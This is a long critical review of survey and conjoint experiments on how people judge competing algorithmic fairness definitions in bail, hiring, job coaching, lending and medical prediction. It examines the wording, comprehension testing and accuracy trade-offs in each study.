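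The wording of the bail survey probably increased support for equalizing false positives. Participants read about defendants "mistakenly denied bail", which identifies a victim and presents the decision as wrong. The survey described outcomes only as the "likelihood of a defendant being granted bail". A survey that described the same 24-point gap in outcomes as Black defendants going home less often than white defendants would probably find more support for closing it.

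The size of the gaps also matters. Participants in the bail experiment chose between closing a 26-point gap in accuracy and closing a 21-point gap in false positive rates. Someone who would accept the accuracy gap to remove a 21-point gap in false positives might not accept it to remove a two-point gap. Srivastava and colleagues tested gaps of many sizes and modeled people's answers on the assumption that larger gaps count for more. The bail experiment used only one gap size for each property, so its percentages could change considerably with different rates.

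Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) attribute the mixed results in this field to both the setting and the method of asking. Haider, Clifton and Yin, in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, also note that preferences often depend heavily on the setting. The setting is a weaker explanation for this disagreement, because both studies concerned criminal justice, one asking about bail and the other about predicting crime. Kandul and colleagues provide better evidence that the method matters. In their experiment, science and engineering students considered an employment agency that offers job coaching. The researchers kept the setting the same but asked some participants to consider how much the decisions benefited people and who deserved coaching. Those participants chose different definitions from participants without this guidance.

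In the bail scenario, at most 47.4% of participants preferred equal false positives to demographic parity. Kandul and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write in their summary that a slim majority preferred equal false positives to both demographic parity and equal accuracy.

One survey left out equal false positives and the other used the word "mistakenly", which largely explains why false positives did well only in the second. The disagreement over accuracy is harder to explain, because there is evidence that neither display nor wording caused it alone. A new survey could test whether display and wording work together by showing one pool of participants every combination of the two displays and two wordings, with the same list of definitions.

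### Inviting people to job interviews

Demographic parity also did poorly in surveys about hiring. In *Human perceptions of fairness*, Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 258 people about an algorithm that invites applicants to job interviews. Participants considered demographic parity less fair than a more complex definition that accounts for whether the invited applicants were eligible. Kandul and colleagues report that the result applies to both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

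An example shows why eligibility would matter here. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified for a job and 20 of 100 in group B are. If the company invites 35 people from each group to interview, at least 15 of those from group B will be unqualified, and at least 15 qualified people in group A will be left out. Under equal opportunity, it could instead invite 80% of the qualified people in each group, which is 40 from group A and 16 from group B. A respondent who trusts the company's measure of qualifications will probably prefer equal opportunity, but one who suspects the measure is unfair may not.

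As with "mistakenly denied bail", the wording of the question makes clear who ought to get the good outcome. Srivastava and colleagues' participants could also see who truly had the outcome, but had to decide whether to use that information. This difference may be why definitions that depend on true outcomes did better in the bail and hiring surveys. It can't fully explain the results, though, because accuracy also depends on true outcomes and did worse than false positives.

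*Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*, which Brookings published in 2024, describes another hiring experiment, this one without a trade-off. It compared several fairness criteria with a control condition that specified none. Only the criterion that ignored applicants' age, gender and race led people to view the algorithm more positively. In the bail experiment, where ignoring race came with unequal accuracy, outcomes or false positives, participants did not significantly prefer it. People may like race-blindness when it involves no trade-off but disagree about what they would give up for it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two surveys also differed in setting.

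A survey can also avoid the conflict by asking about each principle separately. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* asks respondents whether they agree with 12 statements linked to six definitions of fairness, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity. This shows whether somebody likes several definitions at once, which a forced choice hides. But a respondent can agree with statements that no single hiring rule could satisfy together, and her answers don't show which of them she would give up.

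### Moving the threshold

Neither format measures how much inequality people would tolerate. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without technical training chose definitions and also set thresholds for them. For group definitions, the threshold was the largest difference they would still call fair. No two participants set the same thresholds for all three categories of definition. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants' thresholds also varied but were consistently strict, and their priorities shifted during the task. Strict thresholds are hard to interpret on their own, because a respondent can ask for a gap of at most two points without saying how many extra mistakes she would accept to get it.

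Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe an interactive tool meant to make such drawbacks visible. Users set risk thresholds, the cutoffs that turn a score into a decision, and see how the competing definitions trade off. In a hypothetical version for the lender, the score correctly sorts applicants into three categories, with an 80%, 40% or 10% chance of repaying. Group A has 40, 40 and 20 applicants in these categories, and group B has 10, 10 and 80, so on average 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would repay. The user leaves group A's cutoff at 80% and lowers group B's from 80% to 40%.

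| | Group A, cutoff 80% | Group B, cutoff 80% | Group B, cutoff 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Approved, out of repayers | 64% | 40% | 60% |
| Approved, out of defaulters | 16% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Repayers, out of approved | 80% | 80% | 60% |

Lowering the cutoff nearly achieves equal opportunity and brings approval rates closer together, but it violates predictive parity. It also adds ten loans, only four of which are repaid. A user who stops at this cutoff has seen the tradeoff and accepted it, which a participant choosing between two bar charts with fixed rates can't do.

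However, where a user sets the cutoff wouldn't identify her definition of fairness. She might want equal chances for people who would repay, or just more loans for group B, and she might have moved the cutoff further if that had caused fewer extra defaults. Asking her to set cutoffs for several populations with different base rates would help separate these motives. Setting different cutoffs also means treating applicants with the same score differently because of their group. A user who objects to that can only keep the cutoffs equal, whatever she thinks of the resulting gaps.

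Hsiao and colleagues want to learn which Pareto-optimal settings people perceive as fair. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no measure can improve without another getting worse. Limiting the choice to these settings would exclude needlessly bad models, such as Srivastava and colleagues' third algorithm, which was less accurate for both women and men. Hsiao and colleagues also want to test whether the way people are asked can change what they perceive as fair. The Mack Institute at the Wharton School lists the work as a funded research proposal, and the abstract gives no results, so the work is not yet evidence for any definition.

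## What respondents understand and what they are told

A participant in the bail experiment could mistake a false positive rate for a share of all defendants and still pick a model. Researchers can't detect this mistake from her answer alone, so they need to test respondents' understanding. But even people who understand a definition may change their minds about it when they learn more about the case or think about it differently.

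### A test of understanding

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) wrote a comprehension test for *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*. They started with demographic parity because they thought it was the simplest definition. One version presented it as a rule for a hiring manager: women's share of the job offers had to equal their share of the applicants. In pilot interviews, some people answered from their own ideas of fairness, so the survey told participants to apply only the rule and later asked whether they had.

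One of the nine questions describes 100 male and 200 female applicants. The manager sends offers to 10 of the men, and participants have to say whether the rule requires 10, 20, 40 or 50 offers to women. The correct answer is 20, because women are two thirds of the applicants and so must get two thirds of the offers. That way, 10% of each group gets an offer.

Respondents are also asked whether the rule always lets the manager send offers only to the most qualified applicants. The correct answer is no. Suppose half the applicants are women, the manager has ten offers to make, and eight of the ten best applicants are men. The rule requires five offers to each sex, so three of those eight men can't get one.

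In August 2019, 147 adults took the test. Saha and colleagues recruited them through Cint, an online survey service, to roughly match the US population in ethnicity and education. The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Two questions had four options and the other seven had two, so someone guessing every answer would score 4 on average.

Saha and colleagues then checked whether the score measured understanding. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a set of questions are, was 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. Participants who explained the rule correctly in their own words averaged 7.7, while those who explained it wrongly averaged 4.2, about the same as guessing. Those who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1, compared with less than 5 for those who said they had used their own ideas, either alone or alongside the rule.

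### Which definitions were harder?

Early in 2020, Saha and colleagues gave 349 other people from Cint a revised test with added pictures. Each person read one of four rules: demographic parity, equalised odds, or one of the two halves of equalised odds, both of which Saha and colleagues call equal opportunity. One half required the company to make offers to equal shares of unqualified men and women. The other required it to reject equal shares of qualified men and women, which is equivalent to equal true positive rates.

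Participants' answers were less consistent across questions this time, with a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.38 across all four rules. Saha and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that fitted poorly with the rest for each rule and scored participants on the others. The table includes the average score that guessing would produce on the remaining questions.

| Rule | Alpha, all nine questions | Questions kept | Score from guessing | Estimated difference from demographic parity |
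|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.64 | 7 | 43% | – |
| Equalised odds | 0.62 | 8 | 44% | 8 points lower |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.49 | 7 | 43% | 5 points lower |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.39 | 4 | 38% | 11 points lower |

The average score was 53%, so many participants probably had little idea what their rule required. Only the difference for equal false negative rates was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Part of that difference may come from the questions, since someone guessing would score five points lower on the four questions left for this rule than on the seven for demographic parity. Saha and colleagues also chose which questions to keep using the same answers they then scored, so the shortened tests need to be checked on new participants.

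The wording may explain more. Several participants wrote that they didn't understand why a company would reject qualified people, and Saha and colleagues suspect that this confused many of them. The survey could have described the same condition as making offers to equal shares of qualified men and women. The rule for equalised odds included both the clause about rejecting qualified people and a second clause, but its estimated score was no lower. It would be odd if a rule were harder to understand alone than as half of a longer rule. Harrison and colleagues had left equalised odds out of their bail survey because it seemed too hard to explain briefly, but these scores give little reason to think it is especially hard to explain.

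One question in the printed questionnaire also mistakenly describes qualified women as those with low sales instead of high sales. The error appears in the versions for demographic parity and equal false negative rates, and Saha and colleagues kept that question in both scores. If participants saw the same text, the error may have confused the most careful readers.

How well participants thought they understood the rule was a poor guide to how well they actually did. In the first survey, more confident participants tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.39). In the second, confidence and scores were unrelated, although the typical participant agreed that they knew how to apply the rule. Only half of the second group said they had applied just the rule. The others were worse at explaining it and disliked it less, so Saha and colleagues conclude that these participants didn't follow the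 rule strictly because they didn't understand it.

More recent studies have also found gaps in understanding. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers on a dashboard designed for people without technical training. It concludes that such people do not always understand fairness metrics. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants used a parole tool that displayed its own bias. On average, they correctly identified the size of the bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The paper describes this as a high degree of understanding, but if the question about direction had only two possible answers, guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

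### Education and approval

Participants in Saha and colleagues' second survey who had a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. A high school diploma alone made no difference. About 43% of participants had a degree, compared with 29% in the census, so the general public would probably score somewhat lower. Saha and colleagues find this education gap troubling because they expect biased algorithms to do the most harm to marginalised people and those with the least education, who may be less able to object to a rule they don't understand.

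People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, participants who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 out of 9 for comprehension, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. In the second, the correlation between liking a rule and understanding it was −0.11, which is weak because one accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain most people's approval of these rules.

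Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule are more aware of its trade-offs. Careless respondents who tick "agree" for every statement would produce the same pattern. The test may also have contributed, because everyone took it before giving an opinion and several questions pointed to drawbacks, such as whether the rule could require offers to unqualified men. None pointed to an advantage, such as stopping a company from overlooking women. Participants who worked out the right answers had therefore worked out some objections too. Asking half of the participants for their opinion before the test would have shown how much the test contributed.

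### Asking who benefits and who deserves

The 109 science and engineering students in Kandul and colleagues' job-coaching experiment had a better chance of understanding the definitions. They answered practice questions about false positives and false negatives before choosing a definition. The researchers preregistered the experiment and ran it in a Zurich laboratory in March 2024.

Participants read about an employment agency that used a model to predict which unemployed people would find a job if they got coaching. The agency coached everyone with a positive prediction. Coaching cost $10,000 per person, and nobody could find a job without it. Tables showed how many white and Black job seekers the agency had coached and how many could find work.

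Participants then chose the most appropriate of four comparisons between the two groups. Three were accuracy parity, demographic parity and equal opportunity. The fourth, which Kandul and colleagues devised for this scenario, compared the share of all job seekers in each group who got coaching and found a job.

The 54 participants in the control group chose directly from this list. The other 55 first chose one of three descriptions of who benefits:

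- everyone who gets coaching
- only people who get coaching and find a job
- everyone about whom the model is right

Respondents then decided whether the average benefit should be equal for all job seekers or only for those able to find a job. The text suggested a reason for the second option, that coaching people who won't find work wastes money.

Respondents' two answers together determined a fairness definition. For example, if everyone who gets coaching benefits from it, a group's average benefit is the share of its members who get coaching. Making that average equal across groups gives demographic parity if it covers all job seekers, and equal opportunity if it covers only those able to find a job.

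| Comparison | White | Black | Chosen without guidance | Chosen with guidance | Expected from random answers with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, out of all | 77% | 72% | 19 (35%) | 6 (11%) | 17% |
| Coached, out of all | 88% | 67% | 14 (26%) | 8 (15%) | 17% |
| Coached, out of those able to find a job | 78% | 69% | 17 (31%) | 31 (56%) | 50% |
| Coached and found a job, out of all | 69% | 46% | 4 (7%) | 10 (18%) | 17% |

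The rates for equal opportunity, in the third row, can't be right if the other rates are. If 69% of white job seekers got coaching and found a job, and this group was only 78% of the white job seekers able to find one, then another 19% must have been able to find a job but not received coaching. But only 12% of white job seekers didn't get coaching. The printed rates match the share of coached people who found a job, which is what predictive parity compares. The other three rows imply true positive rates of about 95% and 87%. Participants chose a definition before they had to calculate its rates, so the inconsistency probably didn't affect their choices.

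Kandul and colleagues emphasise the fourth comparison, which they think fits the scenario best. They report a significant increase in the share of participants who chose it (z = 3.28), but an increase from 4 of 54 to 10 of 55 gives a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The rise in the share choosing equal opportunity and the fall in the share choosing accuracy parity were larger and are hard to attribute to chance.

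But these changes don't necessarily mean that the guidance changed anyone's opinion, because it also changed the format of the question. Participants could combine their answers to the two questions in six ways, three of which led to equal opportunity. The three descriptions of who benefits differ only for people who can't find a job, so they give the same result once a participant leaves those people out. A participant who answered both questions at random would therefore get equal opportunity half the time. Kandul and colleagues report that the guided choices were consistent with random answers (p = 0.64).

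The participants weren't necessarily guessing, since a group with evenly divided opinions would produce the same results. But the results do mean that the experiment can't distinguish moral reflection from the effect of the format. Kandul and colleagues could have let the guided participants make their final choice from the same list of four definitions as everyone else.

### Guidance or steering?

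Kandul and colleagues argue that their guidance benefits society because it gets people to consider more factors and make better-informed decisions. They also warn that others could use such guidance to manipulate people, and suggest that regulators may need to step in when it is biased or misleading.

There is a good case for asking respondents who benefits, because they may not notice that demographic parity counts every coaching place as a benefit, just as it counts loans that people can't repay. The two questions let them disagree with that assumption without knowing statistics.

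The guidance offered cost as a reason to treat some people as more deserving, though, but didn't mention past discrimination or greater need. Participants also had to value each outcome at either 0 or 1. Someone who thought coaching helped a little even without a job couldn't express this, and whether she rounded up or down could change which definition her answer led to.

Whether the questions guided participants or steered them depends on whether participants would stand by the result. They never got to compare the definition their answers led to with the other three. If most had kept it after comparing them, that would be good evidence that the questions had helped them work out their own opinions. Another useful test would be to give a different group other moral considerations, such as need, and see whether they reached the same definition.

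The choice of definition may in turn affect how fair a decision seems. After choosing, participants calculated the rates for their definition and rated the same set of agency decisions from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.2 among those who had chosen accuracy parity, where the gap between the groups was five points, and 2.5 among those who had chosen the fourth comparison, where the gap was 23 points.

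Kandul and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap, rather than the definition, drives these ratings. That is plausible, but the experiment paired each definition with only one gap size, so it can't really separate their effects. People who chose accuracy parity may also have been happier with the decisions from the start.

### Infra-marginality

Respondents also need some information about the groups. A lender can apply the same standard to everybody and still have different error rates for different groups, because the groups contain different proportions of safe and risky applicants. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

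Suppose a lender knows each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone with a chance of at least 50%. Group A has 50 people with a 90% chance and 50 with a 20% chance. Group B has 50 people with a 60% chance and 50 with a 20% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Repayers, out of approved | 90% | 60% |
| Approved, out of repayers | 82% | 75% |
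| Approved, out of defaulters | 11% | 33% |
| Correct predictions, out of all | 85% | 70% |

The marginal applicant is right at the cutoff, with a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender would treat that person the same way in either group. But the rates in the table are averages that include many people far from the cutoff, and those people differ between the groups. The base rates here are 55% and 40%, but error rates can differ even when base rates are equal, as they did for the same reason in Hedden's two rooms of coin-holders.

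*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains how a common test for bias can mislead. The test compares how often each group repays its loans. If one group repays more often, the lender may have approved only its very best applicants. In this example, the test would wrongly suggest discrimination against group A.

The same test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose that of the 50 stronger applicants in group B, 25 have a 90% chance of repaying and 25 have a 60% chance, and the lender approves only the first 25. Then 90% of approved applicants repay in both groups, even though the lender refused 25 people in group B who met its standard for group A. Simoiu and colleagues developed a test that estimates the cutoffs and the mix of risks in each group together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina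 and found that infra-marginality can make the simpler test misleading in practice.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates reflect how risk is distributed within each group more than the quality of the decisions. That is a good reason not to treat every gap as proof of bias. But a respondent could reasonably call a gap unfair when the lender's records are less informative for one group, because better records could reduce it.

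### When an accuracy gap has an explanation

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge gaps in accuracy between races. Their 85 participants considered a system that predicts cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and Race A had three times as much training data. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B, like the separate models.

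Each participant answered 28 such questions, one for each combination of seven conditions for the separate models' accuracy and four for the amount of data. The models' accuracy was unknown, equal for both races (at two levels), or ten points higher for one race (at two levels for each race). The amount of data was unknown, equal for both races, or three or 20 times as large for Race A.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants gave higher ratings to the two systems with equal accuracy. When participants knew nothing about the separate models, they gave the highest ratings to the system with equal accuracy at the higher level. When the separate models differed in accuracy, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating. Participants therefore judged a ten-point gap more favourably when it matched a difference they already knew about.

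Tong and colleagues overstate their result when they write that participants judged equal accuracy to be unfair if the groups really differed. The system that kept the gap scored significantly higher than the one that was equally accurate at the average level. But its lead over the system that was equally accurate at the higher level was weaker, reaching only p < 0.1 in three of the four conditions. A higher rating for one system also doesn't mean that participants thought the others were unfair.

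It is still surprising that participants didn't prefer the higher-level system by a wide margin. In the example, it would give Race B ten more points of accuracy without reducing accuracy for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that such a system was possible, since the model trained on Race B had reached only 78%. They had to rate the system as fair or unfair without being told how anyone could build it.

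The amount of data seemed to matter too. When Race A had both more data and higher accuracy, the ratings of the three systems didn't differ significantly. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, the system that kept the accuracy gap got significantly higher ratings in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues infer that people accept a gap more readily when they blame it on a harder task rather than a lack of data. That makes sense, because a hospital can collect more data.

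Tong and colleagues did not show participants how common cancer was in each group (the base rate), because people can easily misinterpret base rates. For example, a useless model that always predicts "no cancer" will be very accurate for a group in which cancer is rare. The researchers used the accuracy of the separate models as a substitute, but a gap in accuracy could also come from poor medical records or too little data. The study therefore shows how people react to an existing gap in performance, and only indirectly how they would react to different base rates.

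The 85 respondents were also not typical members of the public. Tong and colleagues recruited them through mailing lists in their university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories, and LinkedIn groups about data science. Fifty-two of them rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Another 295 people either didn't finish the survey or failed checks for careless or inconsistent answers. Besides removing careless answers, these checks may have excluded people who found the questions confusing.

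### Designing a better survey

A designer should test respondents' understanding of every definition they can choose from, including predictive parity and accuracy parity, which Saha and colleagues' test doesn't cover. Respondents could do a small calculation and identify a consequence for each definition, as in the two hiring questions above. The designer should report the scores alongside the score expected from guessing. Half the respondents should take the test after giving their opinions, in case the test questions influence those opinions.

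The results should include all respondents, with separate figures for those who passed the comprehension test and those who didn't. If 60% of all respondents prefer demographic parity but only 40% of those who understand it do, readers need to know both numbers. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* recommends giving more weight to people who score higher on comprehension tests when combining preferences into a policy. Given Saha and colleagues' results, that would reduce the influence of less educated people. Improving the explanation and testing again would be a better first step.

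Respondents should also see each group's base rate, preferably as a count such as "20 of these 100 applicants would repay", and whatever is known about why the rates differ. A gap that reflects missing records may call for a different response from one that reflects a difference in income. A random half of respondents could first answer without this information, to show how much it changes their preferences.

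Finally, the designer should ask the question in more than one format. To test the effect of moral guidance, for example, some respondents could choose from a list of definitions and others could answer questions that lead to one. The survey could use each format with and without the guidance. Everyone could then see the definition they chose or were led to, the decisions it would produce and the alternatives, and change their answer if they wished.

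## Adding the cost in accuracy

When the lender lowered group B's cutoff to come closer to equal opportunity, most of the extra loans went to people who would default, and its accuracy in group B fell from 86% to 84%. A lender that knows each applicant's chance of repaying makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone above 50%. If it departs from that rule to satisfy a fairness definition, it loses some accuracy. A lender with a carelessly built model may be able to improve both fairness and accuracy, but Wilms and Heitz describe the tension between fairness and performance as well known.

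Most of the surveys so far left out the accuracy that may be lost by making an algorithm fairer. Srivastava and colleagues' 20 tests compared algorithms of equal accuracy, so participants could choose demographic parity without giving up any accuracy. To find out how much accuracy people would give up for parity, a survey has to offer it with a less accurate algorithm.

### How a conjoint experiment works

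Marketing firms have long used conjoint experiments to learn which product features people want. Respondents see two profiles, each a list of attributes whose values the researchers pick at random, and choose one. If the profiles describe lenders, those with a low default rate will on average have the same other attributes as the rest. So if people choose them more often, the default rate must be the reason.

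The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute moves from a reference value to another, averaging over the values of all the other attributes.

Suppose lenders in a survey differ in only two ways. Their default rate is 4% or 8%, and their false positive rates for two groups are either equal or ten points apart. The table gives made-up figures for how often people choose each kind of lender over a randomly drawn rival.

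| | Equal rates | Ten-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4% default rate | 75% | 65% |
| 8% default rate | 40% | 20% |

Raising the default rate to 8% lowers support for a lender by 35 points if its false positive rates are equal and by 45 if they aren't, so the AMCE of the higher default rate is −40 points. A gap in false positive rates lowers support by 10 points at the low default rate and 20 at the high one, so its AMCE is −15. Researchers also report marginal means, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes as the level of favourability towards profiles with a given feature. The marginal mean is 57.5% for lenders with equal rates and 42.5% for lenders with a gap.

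An AMCE depends on the values the researchers chose. If most of the lenders had the low default rate, the effect of the gap would be smaller than 15 points, and a 20-point gap might have a larger effect. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) also warns that an attribute with a weak AMCE may still have a strong influence, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

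### Judges, bank managers and algorithms

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran a conjoint experiment with 9,030 US adults. The survey company Qualtrics recruited them in 2022 to match the census on age, gender, race, income, education and region. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers for either pre-trial release or bank loans. Some saw two humans, some saw two algorithms, and others saw one of each.

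Each profile showed the crime or default rate, the false positive rate for white people and the false positive rate for minority people. These numbers varied independently, from 10% to 50% for pre-trial release and from 0% to 10% for loans. A false positive here means jailing a low-risk defendant or refusing a low-risk applicant, so it harms the person judged. Equal false positive rates in the loan scenario are therefore the same as equal opportunity in the lender's example.

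Bansak and Paulson then used a linear regression to estimate how much people's choices depended on each number and on the gap between the two false positive rates.

| A one-point increase in | Change in chance of being chosen, pre-trial release | Change in chance of being chosen, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 points | −4.3 points |
| Minority false positive rate | −0.8 points | −3.6 points |
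| White false positive rate | −0.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Gap between the two rates | −0.2 points | −0.8 points |

The gap had a small but statistically significant effect. In the pre-trial scenario, respondents valued eliminating a 20-point gap about as much as lowering both false positive rates by three points. By the same estimates, they valued it less than a four-point reduction in the crime rate.

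People chose the human judge more often than the algorithm, by 7.6 percentage points, although the two performed equally well on average. An algorithm could offset this preference with a crime rate eight points lower, but Bansak and Paulson estimate that no reduction in the gap would have been enough, even from the maximum of 40 points to zero. The weights were much the same for humans and algorithms, so respondents didn't demand more equality from a machine.

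The crime rate's first-place ranking is less certain than the last-place ranking of the gap in false positive rates. Bansak and Paulson concede that the label "crime rate" may have made that number seem more important than one called a "false positive rate". They treat the crime rate as an overall false negative rate, but respondents could also have read it as the share of released defendants who commit a crime. The two false positive rates and the gap between them are easier to compare because all three are on the same scale.

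### What people named and what they chose

After the ten comparisons, respondents ranked three goals for the decisions.

| Ranked first | Pre-trial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the crime or default rate low | 54% | 58% |
| Keeping false positive rates equal across races | 26% | 24% |
| Keeping the false positive rate low | 20% | 18% |

More respondents said their first priority was equal false positive rates than said it was low ones, but the choices they had just made gave each group's rate at least three times the weight of the gap between groups. Bansak and Paulson also analysed the choices separately by stated priority, and the false positive rates and the gap kept roughly the same order of importance whichever priority respondents had stated. This suggests that the average was not concealing a quarter of respondents who cared a lot about equality.

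They offer two explanations. People may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or they may have thought they were supposed to endorse it. Bansak and Paulson cite earlier research suggesting that people feel less pressure to give the socially expected answer in a conjoint experiment than when asked directly in a survey.

The weights also suggest a third explanation. Someone who worries that minority defendants suffer more wrongful jailing can pick the judge with the lowest minority rate, without comparing it with the white rate. In the regression, that choice adds to the weight on the minority rate instead of the weight on the gap. Suppose a judge wrongly jails 40% of low-risk minority defendants and 20% of low-risk white defendants, and then changes to 30% of each. By the published estimates, the judge's chance of being chosen rises by about six points. The lower minority rate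 adds eight points, the higher white rate subtracts six, and closing the gap adds four. If the starting rates were reversed, the rise would be only two points.

So respondents valued equality more when it helped minorities, and the weight on the gap alone doesn't fully capture this. The extra weight on the minority rate was especially large among non-white respondents and Democrats, and absent among Republicans. But even six points is a modest reward for eliminating a 20-point gap.

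### A gap that respondents had to work out

A more serious objection is that the tables didn't show the gap between the two false positive rates. To take it into account, respondents had to subtract one rate from the other for each decision-maker and compare the results, ten times. Someone who just looked for low numbers could finish much faster. The introduction had explained that unequal rates raise concerns about fairness and racial discrimination, but Bansak and Paulson left the subtraction to respondents to avoid steering them towards the gap.

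Bansak and Paulson checked whether having to calculate the gap themselves had put respondents off. If it had, the gap should have mattered more to respondents who took longer over the survey or had a college degree. It mattered almost exactly as much to them as to everyone else. This is somewhat reassuring, but slow, well-educated respondents may have skipped the subtraction too. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that they don't know how people would behave if the table included the gap. Adding it as a fourth row for a random half of respondents would have answered the question.

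Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, give a theoretical reason to expect a difference. They argue that experiments focus attention on whatever the researchers display, which can exaggerate an attribute's effect, reverse its direction or change which attribute matters most. In one study they cite, voters punished corrupt politicians in a survey but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor. Fu and Li predicted that an attribute's effect would shrink or even reverse as researchers added more attributes, and they report support for this from existing experiments and their own new ones.

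Their argument also limits what a fourth row could establish, because no neutral display would reveal how much weight people truly give the gap. Adding the row would probably increase that weight, but partly because it would draw attention to the gap. Outside a survey, someone might read a news story that reports a racial disparity and never mentions the crime rate.

### Equal treatment against equal impact

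In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (2025), Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues showed respondents the disparity and had them choose each time between two kinds of algorithm. An "equal treatment" algorithm ignores characteristics such as gender and race, but may make more mistakes about some groups. An "equal impact" algorithm reduces such differences but loses some accuracy.

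Mourali and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a bank that approves anyone with at least a 55% chance of repaying. It approves 83% of the people who would repay in one group and 60% in the other, and its decisions are 70% accurate. Lowering the cutoff to 30% for everybody nearly equalises the two approval rates but reduces accuracy to 55%. Lowering it only for the disadvantaged group reduces accuracy less, to 65%, but means applying different rules to different people, which could be illegal.

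Their main experiment, in August 2023, had 1,975 US adults from Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant made 12 choices, four each about lending, insurance and healthcare. A table gave seven facts that varied at random, including the accuracy of both algorithms, the group that equal treatment disadvantaged, the size of the disadvantage and how serious a refusal would be. The accuracy lost and the size of the disadvantage affected participants' choices most.

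| Share choosing equal impact | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By accuracy lost under equal impact | 65% | 56% | 39% |
| By disadvantage under equal treatment | 47% | 53% | 61% |

Support for equal impact fell by 25 points when the accuracy loss was 20% rather than 5%, and rose by 14 points when the disadvantage was 20% rather than 5% (average marginal component effects, or AMCEs). Each point of lost accuracy therefore counted a little less than twice as much as a point of disadvantage. In Bansak and Paulson's pre-trial scenario, a point on the crime rate counted more than five times as much as a point on the gap. Displaying the disparity may explain some of the difference between these ratios, but so may the name "equal impact", since participants could tell from it which algorithm was meant to help.

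Participants picked equal impact in 53.5% of all choices. That figure means little because it depends on which accuracy losses the researchers included. Without the 20% losses, it would have been about 60%.

The description of the disadvantage was also ambiguous. Participants read, for example, that women were "20% more likely to be misclassified than men". If an algorithm is 90% accurate and judges equal numbers of men and women, this literally means error rates of about 9% for men and 11% for women. Many people probably imagined a gap of 20 percentage points, about ten times the actual gap.

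Even on that second reading, equal impact often helped nobody. Suppose equal treatment is 80% accurate overall, with 85% for men and 75% for women, and equal impact is 70% accurate for both. Equal impact then makes predictions less accurate for women as well as men. With equal numbers of men and women, equal impact improves predictions for women only if the loss in accuracy is less than half the disadvantage. Of the nine combinations in the experiment, only a 5% loss with a 20% disadvantage meets this condition. So participants who rejected equal impact at a 20% loss may not have been opposed to helping women.

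### The follow-up experiment

Mourali and colleagues suspected that the percentages were too abstract, so they ran a second experiment about loans that gave counts of mistakes instead. The 594 participants, again from Prolific, had passed three comprehension questions. Equal treatment always classified 90 of 100 applicants correctly. In the version with the largest disparity, it wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. Equal impact wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups but was less accurate overall. Each participant saw one size of disparity and five levels of accuracy. The researchers dropped the lowest accuracy level from their main analysis because a typing error had given one group a refusal rate of 917%.

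| Accuracy lost | Predicted chance of choosing equal impact |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 83% |
| 5 points | 68% |
| 10 points | 38% |
| 15 points | 15% |

Support also rose with the disparity, from 29% when the refusal rates differed by 4 points to 50% at 10 points and 73% at 20. These figures are predictions for a participant with typical leanings, and leanings varied widely. Across all participants, the fall from 83% to 15% would be closer to 71% to 27% by a standard approximation, which is still steep.

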